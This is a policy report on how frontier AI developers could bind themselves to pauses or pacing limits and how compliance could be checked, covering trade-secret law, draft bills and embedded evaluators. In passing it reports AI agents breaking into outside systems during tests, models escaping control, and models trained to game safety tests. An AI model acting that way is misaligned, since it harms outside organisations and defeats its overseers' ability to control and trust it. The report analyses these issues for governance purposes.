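Nuclear utilities did not compete as AI developers do. When they founded INPO, most sold electricity in their own territories at regulated prices, so they could help a weak plant elsewhere without losing customers. Some now compete in certain areas, but INPO says they still share safety information. It excludes power-market data and the details of each plant's evaluation from this sharing, and expects members not to use what they learn for competitive advantage.

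AI developers would find that promise hard to keep. A Google engineer who spent a week inspecting OpenAI's training methods would be unlikely to forget them after returning to Google. Brokers do compete for customers, and FINRA inspects them with its own employees instead of borrowing staff from their rivals. FINRA's way of staffing inspections would suit AI better than INPO's.

In nuclear power, safety also saved plant owners money more directly. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown costs a plant roughly $10 million. Better security might also save an AI developer money, but a slower pace would probably reduce its sales.

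None of the three systems limited how much its members could produce. INPO does not tell utilities to generate less electricity, FINRA does not cap the number of trades, and Responsible Care left each company to set its own targets. The three are useful precedents for safety standards and inspections, but cartels are closer precedents for an agreement to limit output.

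## What could the developers bind themselves to, and in what form?

A limit on output is one of the hardest promises for rivals to keep, but AI developers could start with easier ones, the least restrictive of which is to report incidents. A company whose agents broke into an outside system would have to tell the other developers or an authority within a set time, which might embarrass the company but wouldn't slow it down. Minimum safety standards cost more because every company has to pay for secure computer systems and for staff to watch its agents, but each company still sets its own timetable.

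Testing before release can delay a product, but the developer can still use the finished model internally, where it may already be writing code for its successor. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so a rule that applied only to releases would not have covered that test.

A pause triggered by a test result costs a developer nothing until a model fails the test, but could then cost billions of dollars in revenue. A limit on pace applies all the time. It might cap the computing power used for training, hold back models above a certain capability until safeguards improve, or make developers wait before using a new model for AI research. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor without human involvement.

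Companies gain little by breaking the milder promises, so these promises need less enforcement. But only triggered pauses and limits on the pace of development would do much to slow the race.

### Pausing when a model fails a test

Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, worked out how a triggered pause could operate. Their scheme has five steps:

1. The developer or an outside organisation tests each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software flaws or helping to design a biological weapon.
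2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and any similar models. It also restricts access to similar models already in use and stops publishing related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The first developer contains the model, for example by cutting it off from other computers, then investigates why it failed and adds safeguards.
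5. Work resumes once the models meet a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

Unlike the pause letter of March 2023, this scheme would have developers pause only after finding evidence of danger. Amodei asked what anyone would have done with the extra time from a pause. Under this scheme, researchers could use it to study the dangerous model. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent thought laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

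The paper does not define how bad a result must be to count as a failure, or how similar two models must be before the second developer has to pause. The lack of a similarity threshold is especially awkward for rivals, since a developer cannot easily compare its model with one it has never seen.

Developers could also act in bad faith under the scheme. A leading developer might dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its competitors, and a developer that was behind might want one to catch up. Alaga and Schuett would counter this with transparent testing and whistleblower protection, since faking a result would probably require several teams to keep quiet. Developers could also train models to pass the tests without making them safer, or release a different version from the one they tested. The version of GPT-4 that outside evaluators examined, for instance, differed from the one OpenAI released.

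A pause would not necessarily stop progress either, because researchers could keep improving their methods on small models and then make a sudden leap when large training runs resumed. Members would also have to stop releasing frontier models with open weights, since they could not restrict access to them later. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett thought fears of China catching up were overblown, partly because Chinese companies seemed to be behind and the pauses would be short. But Chinese open-weight models have been catching up since then.

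The paper describes four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who enforces the pause. Under voluntary pausing, developers publish their test results, and public pressure pushes them to pause. Under a pausing agreement, they sign a contract and monitor one another. In the third version, they all hire the same auditor, which tests their models and tells them when to stop and restart. In the fourth, the law requires testing and pausing, and a regulator enforces both. Alaga and Schuett consider voluntary pausing the easiest to achieve but the least desirable. They think the shared auditor comes close to the best compromise for now, and that the law should eventually require pauses.

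### Promises that companies made alone

Voluntary pausing depends on promises that nobody can enforce, and two earlier promises suggest how such promises fare. The first is the promise in OpenAI's 2018 Charter to stop competing with a rival that was close to building human-level AI and help it instead. The Charter defines such AI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and it limits the promise to a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project". It gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements.

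No rival can invoke this clause without first persuading OpenAI that it shares OpenAI's values, is careful enough and is about to win. It would have to do this when OpenAI had most to lose by agreeing.

Anthropic made a more specific promise in its September 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped that pledge. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The change is understandable, since a company achieves little by stopping alone. But it also shows that a one-sided promise is weakly binding, because Anthropic could end it without anyone else's consent.

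A promise made by one company can still spread to others. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he says, other companies almost always take more interest in that practice. OpenAI's pledge to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators shows that rivals sometimes follow. This kind of pressure probably works better for practices that attract staff than for those that make a company lose its lead.

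Anthropic's latest steps are modest compared with what it wants the law to require. It has postponed pretraining of its next model, the first large stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using new frontier models to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera y Anthropic retrasa* adds that he presents Anthropic's steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. Meanwhile, Anthropic and OpenAI have kept releasing frontier models. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, as Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes.

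### Who could enforce a promise?

| Form | Who can enforce it | How a party can leave |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided promise | Nobody, though the public can apply pressure | It rewrites its policy |
| Contract between developers | The other signatories, through a court or arbitrator | It gives notice if the contract allows, or breaks the contract and pays |
| Parallel contracts with one auditor | The auditor | It lets its contract expire or changes auditor |
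| Membership rules of a common body | The body | It resigns |
| Conditional promise | Nobody until enough others join, then whoever the underlying contract or law names | It withdraws before then, or later if the terms allow |
| Statute | A regulator and the courts | It leaves the market or gets the law changed |

The terms for leaving matter as much as the penalties. A member that can resign with a week's notice can do so just before it starts a forbidden training run. If it has to give a year's notice and follow the rules until the year is up, its rivals have time to respond.

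A contract between the developers would give each the right to act against a breach. Alaga and Schuett suggest that an independent arbitrator, such as a panel of experts, could settle disputes. But in many countries it is difficult to force a company to keep a promise, so a developer might break the pause and treat the penalty as a business expense. Penalties tied to revenue would make a breach more expensive. The other signatories might also ignore a breach if a lawsuit would expose their own conduct or attract the attention of competition authorities. A later section considers whether antitrust law would allow such a contract.

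With parallel contracts, each developer makes its promises to a shared auditor instead of to the other developers. Each lets the auditor test its models and tell the others about a failure, and agrees to pause when the auditor reports a failure at another developer. This arrangement is weak because the auditor polices the companies that pay it. A developer told to pause might threaten to sue for lost profits or look for a more lenient auditor. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett knew of only one organisation that could do the job, the group now called METR. Competing auditors would give developers more choice, but they would have to agree on what counts as a failure before one auditor's finding could make every developer pause.

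Under membership rules, a common body would replace the auditor as the go-between. Alaga and Schuett proposed that the Frontier Model Forum make pausing a condition of membership, but the agreement the Forum announced in 2025 covers only information sharing. The planned Standards Authority could adopt such a rule, but, like the chemical industry's association, it would have little power over a member willing to leave.

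A conditional promise takes effect only when enough others have made it too. This removes one of the main reasons not to sign. In the two-company example given earlier, a company that kept the agreement while its rival broke it got 0. If a company signs a conditional promise and its rival does not, neither is bound, and the company gets 2, the same as if nobody had signed. Once the promise takes effect, however, each company can still raise its payoff from 6 to 10 by cheating in secret, because the condition does nothing to detect or punish a breach.

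It is difficult to decide how many companies must join before the agreement takes effect. If three of the five are enough, the other two can speed ahead. If all five must join, any one of them can block the agreement or demand favours for signing. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change could take effect only once it covered 55 per cent of industrialised countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States declined to ratify it, the remaining countries needed Russia to reach that figure, which gave Russia considerable bargaining power.

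Restraint is easier when rivals share it, and in June 2026 Anthropic said it would expect to slow down if other developers verifiably did the same. This was close to a conditional promise, but an expectation is weaker than a commitment. A binding version would have to specify which companies must join, how much each must slow down, and who would verify it.

### Anthropic's draft bill

A statute does not need the developers' consent, but they can still influence what it says. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated privately in Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) traces the bill to a framework that Anthropic published in June. The framework applies only to developers of very large models, and only if they have more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

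The bill would make developers test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators would register with the department and review each developer regularly. The developer could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

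The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of a disaster that killed or badly hurt more than 50 people or did over $1 billion of damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) points out that fraud would not count. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would first have to convince a federal judge in Washington.

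*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July. Anthropic's draft sets no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft would require the judge to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that it does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.

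The draft bill would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks this would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court order against a dangerous model. If he is right, the bill would create a federal government backstop but weaken the one the states provide.

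There is a case for limiting the government's power, but a judge can guard against abuse without such a high threshold for danger. In June the Trump administration forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Bullock, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepts that a company might reasonably fear a president who disliked it. He also thinks the draft handles auditors' access to information better than the FRONTIER Act does.

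Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the critics in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino promised to revise the section on state laws and said the company was looking for ways to stop developers from shopping around for evaluators. He defended the court's role but agreed that the bar should not be so high that the government could never use its power. He said the draft had responded to the summer's incidents by letting a court halt a model's internal use and by requiring reports when a model broke out and reached outside systems.

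Mowshowitz replied that the Hugging Face break-in would not have reached the thresholds of $1 billion or 50 people. That is a strong objection to the rule for blocking models, but a weaker one to the reporting requirement, because according to Cimino the developer would have had to report such an escape.

### Amodei's five principles

The draft contained no limit on the industry's pace, and Cimino said Anthropic was still working out whether the idea could become law. Six weeks later, in his November essay, Amodei outlined legislation that would include one. The essay's five principles would apply only to frontier companies, and Diario TI sets out the details:

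1. Companies would assess a model's alignment, monitoring and security whenever they began to train it or use it internally, as well as at release. They would also report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
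3. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, in an arrangement similar to bank supervision.
4. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next frontier models, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
5. A company could not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. Amodei prefers this to caps on computing power, but he proposes no figures and would leave the thresholds to a qualified agency.

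Suppose a developer finished a much more capable model every 120 days. With a 14-day wait, it could use its newest model for AI research on 106 of those days, or 88 per cent of the time. A 60-day wait would reduce that to 50 per cent and a 90-day wait to 25 per cent. During the wait it could still use the previous model, so research would slow down but not stop.

The essay and the draft also differ on state laws. Amodei now wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and complying with it would not protect companies from lawsuits. He argues that self-regulation is not enough because one company that ignored the rules could endanger the public.

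Some critics think the plan does too little. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026), Andrew Yoon of the safety group CivAI calls the waiting periods too short and says nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligent AI (AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities) and a pause on advanced development until federal rules are in place.

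Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, doubt that regulators can judge models one at a time, because nobody knows how to reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. They fear that companies would continue dangerous work with official approval. This objection applies especially to Amodei's second and fifth principles, since both depend on such judgements. A fixed waiting period depends less on these judgements, although somebody would still have to decide which models were "much more capable".

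Mowshowitz welcomes the proposal for risk assessments but expects companies to game them. He says Anthropic itself has already written one safety framework to satisfy a California law and another that it actually follows.

Bullock agrees with much of the essay but doubts that Anthropic will act on it, because the only federal bill the company has supported was its own weaker draft. Amodei says getting as much of the plan as possible into law will be one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests that someone write the strong bill the essay describes, so that Anthropic has to say publicly whether it supports the bill.

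## How do secrecy and trade-secret law limit monitoring?

An outsider checking the waiting period that Amodei proposes would need to know when the developer finished a new model and what its researchers used during the wait. Developers usually keep both facts secret. Trade-secret law helps them do so, but it does not stop them from disclosing both to an inspector.

### What developers hide, and who would need to see it

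Developers closely guard their training methods, training data and the amount of computing power they use. They also have some unreleased models, and internal test results that show what those models can do and how they misbehave. The table gives a rough judgement of which of these a monitor would need to see under each kind of agreement.

| Agreement | Training methods | Training data | Computing power | Unreleased models | Internal test results |
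|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | No | No | No | Only a model involved in an incident | Only those about the incident |
| Minimum safety standards | Only safety and security measures | No | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| Testing before release | No | Rarely | No | The model awaiting release | Yes |
| Pause after a failed test | Enough to tell which models are similar | Sometimes | Yes, to confirm that training has stopped | Yes | Yes |
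| Cap on computing power | Only if the cap allows for better algorithms | No | Yes | Only that they exist | No |
| Wait before using a model for research | No | No | Yes, to see which models researchers are running | Yes | Yes, to compare it with the previous model |

Monitors could do most of these jobs without seeing training data or the full details of training methods. Access to computing records and unreleased models matters much more. The exception would be checking a limit on how companies structure their training runs, because a monitor would have to know how the developer trains its models. Holland & Knight (2026) list such a limit among the forms of coordination that Amodei has suggested.

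Public information is a poor substitute. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the latest edition of an annual survey, found that developers were most secretive about training data and computing power. It scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their main models, and the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40. The scores clustered around 75, 35 and 15, according to Stanford University (2025). Meta dropped from 60 to 31. Some of the decline may come from changes to the survey, since this was the first edition to revise the original indicators, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

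### What counts as a trade secret

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a trade secret sue in federal court. Almost any business, scientific or technical information can qualify, but the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also have economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means, such as independent invention or reverse engineering (working out how a product was made by studying it).

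A new training algorithm easily meets the second condition. The size of a training run probably does too, because rivals could use it to decide how much to spend. A failed safety test may qualify if rivals could learn something from it about building a better model, but avoiding embarrassment is not obviously the kind of value the Act protects.

Reasonable measures need not be perfect. A company has to share some secrets with employees, suppliers and lawyers, and the secrets stay protected if those people have a duty to keep them confidential. If one of them leaks a secret, the owner can sue the leaker and anyone who uses it when they know, or have reason to know, that it was leaked. If the owner tells someone who has no duty of confidentiality, it may have nobody to sue, and a court may decide that it did not take reasonable measures. Publishing a secret ends its protection because rivals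 then know it.

A developer can therefore let an evaluator, or even a rival, read its training records under a confidentiality agreement without losing its trade-secret rights.

The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive, also from 2016, has a very similar definition. It protects people who reveal a secret to expose misconduct or illegal activity, provided they act to protect the general public interest. It also leaves in force any law that requires companies to disclose information to the public or the authorities in the public interest.

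### When secrets reach a government

Under the US Freedom of Information Act, anyone can request a federal agency's records, but the Act's fourth exemption lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information they received from outsiders. Many courts used to ask whether release would cause the company substantial competitive harm. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected that test and held that the exemption applies at least when a company customarily keeps the information private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A separate law makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without legal authority.

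A developer can thus report to the Commerce Department with little fear that its rivals will read the report. This is a drawback for a pacing agreement, because the rivals can't use the report to check the developer's compliance.

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court considered the government's own disclosure of companies' trade secrets. Companies that wanted to sell pesticides had to give health and safety data to the Environmental Protection Agency. Congress later let the agency publish some of the data and use one company's data to assess another's product. Monsanto argued that this took its property without the compensation the Constitution requires.

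The Court agreed that trade secrets can be property, but the result depended on when Monsanto had submitted its data. For data submitted between 1972 and 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality if the company had marked it as a trade secret, so disclosing or using it could require compensation. The government owed nothing for data submitted before 1972, when the law had no such guarantee. It also owed nothing for data submitted after 1978, because the law by then specified how the agency might use and disclose the data, and Monsanto accepted those terms when it applied to sell its products.

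A legislature that wants monitors to publish evidence about AI training should say so before collection begins, though such notice may not always be enough. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made cigarette makers' ingredient lists public, even though the law gave the companies notice.

Employees can also reveal secrets to the government. The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover telling a journalist or a rival. Breaking a private agreement between developers would probably not count as a violation of law, so an engineer who reported a training run that the agreement forbids could face a lawsuit.

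The California Legislature's frontier AI law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, partly closes this gap. It bars developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also comply with the safety frameworks they publish. If a developer wrote a pacing promise into its framework, breaking the promise might violate the act, and an employee who reported it would then have stronger protection. But the act protects only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents, which may leave out the people who run the data centres. A developer could also drop the promise by publishing a revised framework and its reasons within 30 days.

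### What frontier AI laws let companies redact

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risks. They may redact only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could look at it later.

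A developer must publish the public report only when it makes a model available to others. If the model stays inside the company, a large developer instead sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The office must limit access to the summary to staff with a specific need to know.

Developers also have to report critical safety incidents to the office, usually within 15 days. These reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but must consider the risk to trade secrets, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. The act does not provide for sharing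 the reports with other developers.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also allows developers to redact trade secrets from the safety documents they publish. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have let state officials request a copy with only the redactions federal law required. New York later rewrote the act to follow California's more closely.

European officials can see more because the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give the European Commission's AI Office technical documentation on request, including the computing power used for training. The Commission can also evaluate a model and demand access to it, including its source code. Article 78 requires officials and the experts they appoint to protect trade secrets and request only data they strictly need. The AI Office could learn that a developer had exceeded a limit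 on computing power, but Article 78 would make it hard to share the evidence with the other companies.

### Anthropic's redacted risk report

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published a partly redacted report on the risks from its models. The report disclosed Model 2, an internal system that Anthropic had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described it as apparently more powerful than Mythos, the company's top model. A rival comparing products on the market would not have known about Model 2 without the report.

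The report also disclosed that for eleven months, filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone make biological weapons did not run on conversations with outside contractors. About 50,000 people had access and produced 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The setting that disabled the filters also disabled logging. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. It had overlooked these conversations in its previous risk report, in February.

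Anthropic withheld one incident in full. Before publication, it had given its own model Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to check the draft for misleading statements and excessive redactions. Mythos 5's review called the draft candid overall, but judged the withheld incident to be among the most informative about whether the models were safe, and argued that Anthropic could have published a more abstract account of it. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but did not restore the incident.

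This is unusual evidence, since the reviewer was a product of the company under review and took only 24 minutes, but it had seen the incident, which no outside critic had. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) praised Anthropic for disclosing so many embarrassing failures it could have hidden. But he worried that the redacted incident might be worse than the published ones, and that Anthropic called the failures it listed only a "representative sample".

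The rules for these redactions come mainly from the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The policy allows the company to withhold material for legal reasons, to protect intellectual property, public safety or privacy, or for other reasons it does not list. Anthropic must disclose that each redaction exists and aims to explain it briefly, but warns that many explanations will be "very high-level".

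The policy requires an outside review only if a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review. The trust had not requested one for the August report.

### xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI

Developers also learn about one another by hiring each other's staff. In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of recruiting xAI employees to obtain source code and other secrets about the Grok chatbot. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026. She found that xAI had described what its former employees did but had not alleged misconduct by OpenAI itself (Reuters, *US judge dismisses xAI trade-secrets lawsuit against rival OpenAI for now*, 2026).

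xAI filed a new complaint, which Konduparty (2026) says centred on a former senior engineer. Lin dismissed that too, on 15 June, and did not allow xAI to amend it again. She ruled that asking a new employee to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

The ruling concerns one complaint before one trial judge, but it suggests that a developer can learn a lot from recruits without breaking the law. Using that knowledge to enforce an agreement would be riskier. If OpenAI publicly accused xAI of a secret training run and cited a former xAI engineer, xAI would have much better evidence for its next lawsuit.

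Litigation also gives developers a reason to be strict with monitors. Beck Reed Riden's *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI* notes that an earlier version of xAI's complaint explained how the company had protected its secrets. Every company that sues under the Defend Trade Secrets Act has to show this. If xAI had shown those secrets to an evaluator without a confidentiality agreement, OpenAI could have argued that they were no longer secret.

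### How secrecy weakens enforcement

Secrecy lengthens the detection lag. Anthropic's missing filters are a rough guide to how long a breach might stay hidden, although they were an accident and broke no agreement. The problem lasted eleven months, and the public learned of it four months after it ended, for a total lag of five quarters. In the example near the start of this report, the longest tolerable lag was two quarters if the race might end at any time. A breach that a developer tried to hide could presumably take longer to expose.

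Secrecy also weakens promises that depend on what rivals do. Anthropic's policy, for example, still commits it to delay development if it has a significant lead, but only if there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model. Anthropic also promises to match its competitors' safety measures, but only if there is strong evidence that all of them have made their own highly capable models safe. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions apply, so the promises bind it less often when rivals keep their secrets well.

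A monitor that sees the evidence may be unable to publish it. For example, when METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, it had access to five passages that the public could not read and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) tries to mark the conclusions that draw on nonpublic evidence, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement on those points.

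Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers may publish their criticisms but not confidential information, such as a model's architecture, cost or size. If a reviewer bound by these terms found that a training run had exceeded an agreed cap on computing power, it could publish its concern but probably not the figures that would prove it. The developer could deny the breach, and its rivals would have to choose whom to believe before deciding how to respond.

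Developers and monitors may also disagree about what the monitor is entitled to see. In the summer of 2026, after disclosing that its models had attacked outside organisations during tests, Anthropic gave METR wide access to transcripts and let employees share confidential information. But the agreement initially ran for only eight weeks, and any extension would need Anthropic's consent.

Anthropic did not fully answer questions from members of Congress about the incidents, according to a follow-up letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026). The questions included which models and what period Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs had covered, and what the models' reasoning showed. None of them asks for a training recipe, though a model's reasoning can be commercially sensitive.

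### The case for keeping secrets

Some secrecy protects the public. Detailed descriptions of a company's security could make it easier to steal a model's weights, the numbers set during training. A thief could then run the model without its developer's safeguards.

Rivals can also copy a model's abilities without stealing its weights, by collecting large numbers of its answers and training another model on them. This is called distillation, and the copy may inherit dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. Mowshowitz observes that preventing distillation is a reason to hide much of a model's written reasoning from users. But hiding it deprives outsiders of one of the best ways to notice a model planning something it should not.

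Giving monitors access creates its own risks. In the spring of 2026, a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks those models included Mythos Preview, an early version of Mythos, without its biological filters. Nobody took the weights, but the episode shows that outsiders with limited access can obtain more than the developer intended.

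Secrecy can protect customers too. If developers knew one another's costs, prices and release plans, they could more easily agree to keep prices high or delay products, since each could see at once whether the others were cooperating. Secrecy also lets companies profit from expensive research that rivals would otherwise copy. In a close race, a leader that knows how near its rivals are may cut back on safety to stay ahead.

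These arguments are strongest against publication and sharing with competitors, and weaker against giving access to a small team of evaluators with a duty of confidentiality and no product to sell. An agreement might also make some secrecy less necessary. Anthropic's policy suggests that companies in a credible industry-wide safety regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their model weights.

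### Do companies claim more secrecy than the law requires?

Trade-secret law protects companies that keep their information secret, but it rarely requires them to do so. Contracts, national-security rules and privacy laws can require secrecy, but a developer's refusal to reveal its own computing budget is usually a business decision.

The differences between companies support this. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, IBM had the highest score, and companies that mainly sell to other businesses scored about five times as many points as the rest for openness about data, computing power and other inputs. Many of these companies operate under the same American trade-secret law as the frontier developers. But IBM does not compete at the frontier, so it may have less to lose from disclosure.

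Anthropic's documents also distinguish withholding information for commercial reasons from withholding it out of legal necessity. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* on an earlier model withheld commercially sensitive information where the company saw no "commensurate public benefit" in revealing it. Anthropic's current policy allows redactions to protect "confidential business information", which can include more than trade secrets. SB 53 has no such general exception for the documents it requires, although most of what Anthropic redacted may well qualify as trade secrets.

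Anthropic allows itself to withhold much less from outside reviewers. Under the policy, it can do so only to obey the law or to preserve its legal rights, for example if sharing the material would endanger its right to treat it as confidential. Anthropic expects this to be uncommon, and it may not withhold material merely because it is sensitive or might leak. It had already shown METR all the redacted text in its *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) and asked whether the redactions were appropriate.

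So at least one frontier developer accepts that it can show outsiders nearly everything without losing its trade secrets. It is less clear whether the incident missing from the August report needed to be kept from the public. Anthropic may have withheld it for security or privacy reasons rather than to protect trade secrets, and nobody independent of the company has publicly assessed the decision.

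## How can compliance be checked without giving away secrets?

A rival needs to know only whether a developer kept its promise, which may come down to a yes or a no. The difficulty is getting that answer without revealing the developer's training records. The table lists the main ways to do it.

| Method | Who sees the secrets | What rivals can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | A few outsiders working inside the company | The conclusions the evaluators may publish | The company controls part of their access |
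| Periodic audits | An audit team, for a limited time | An opinion on the period under review | Breaches between audits stay hidden for months |
| Neutral data body | The body's staff, or nobody if software does the sum | Pass or fail, or a combined total | It relies on honest data |
| Reports by employees | Whoever receives the report | Little until someone confirms it | Employees risk their jobs |
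| Counting chips and their use | Inspectors | Whether a training run stayed under a limit | Chips may be doing undeclared work |
| Signed statements from chips | Almost nobody | Which software the chips loaded | The chips' owner can tamper with them |
| Cryptographic proofs | Nobody | That a stated calculation was correct | They are far too slow for large models |

### Evaluators who work inside the company

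Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise about pace. Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator in September 2026. On 15 October it announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its rivals. METR has an internal firewall for the same reason.

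METR can publish what it finds about risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can insist on narrowly defined redactions, and METR can question them publicly without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier investigate one narrow question and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has started in that tier.

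OpenAI followed on 16 November, introducing four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Apollo Research is examining whether models could secretly work against their developer. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire is studying the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

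*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms for working inside OpenAI. Six people will work there for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to redact confidential evidence, but it may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

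Altman had promised employee-level access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups really seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz is glad the programme exists but agrees that it falls short of Altman's pledge.

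None of OpenAI's four assignments is to check the size of its training runs or the time between them. METR's team at Anthropic can see more, but the developers have not agreed on a pace for it to check.

### What METR found at OpenAI and Anthropic

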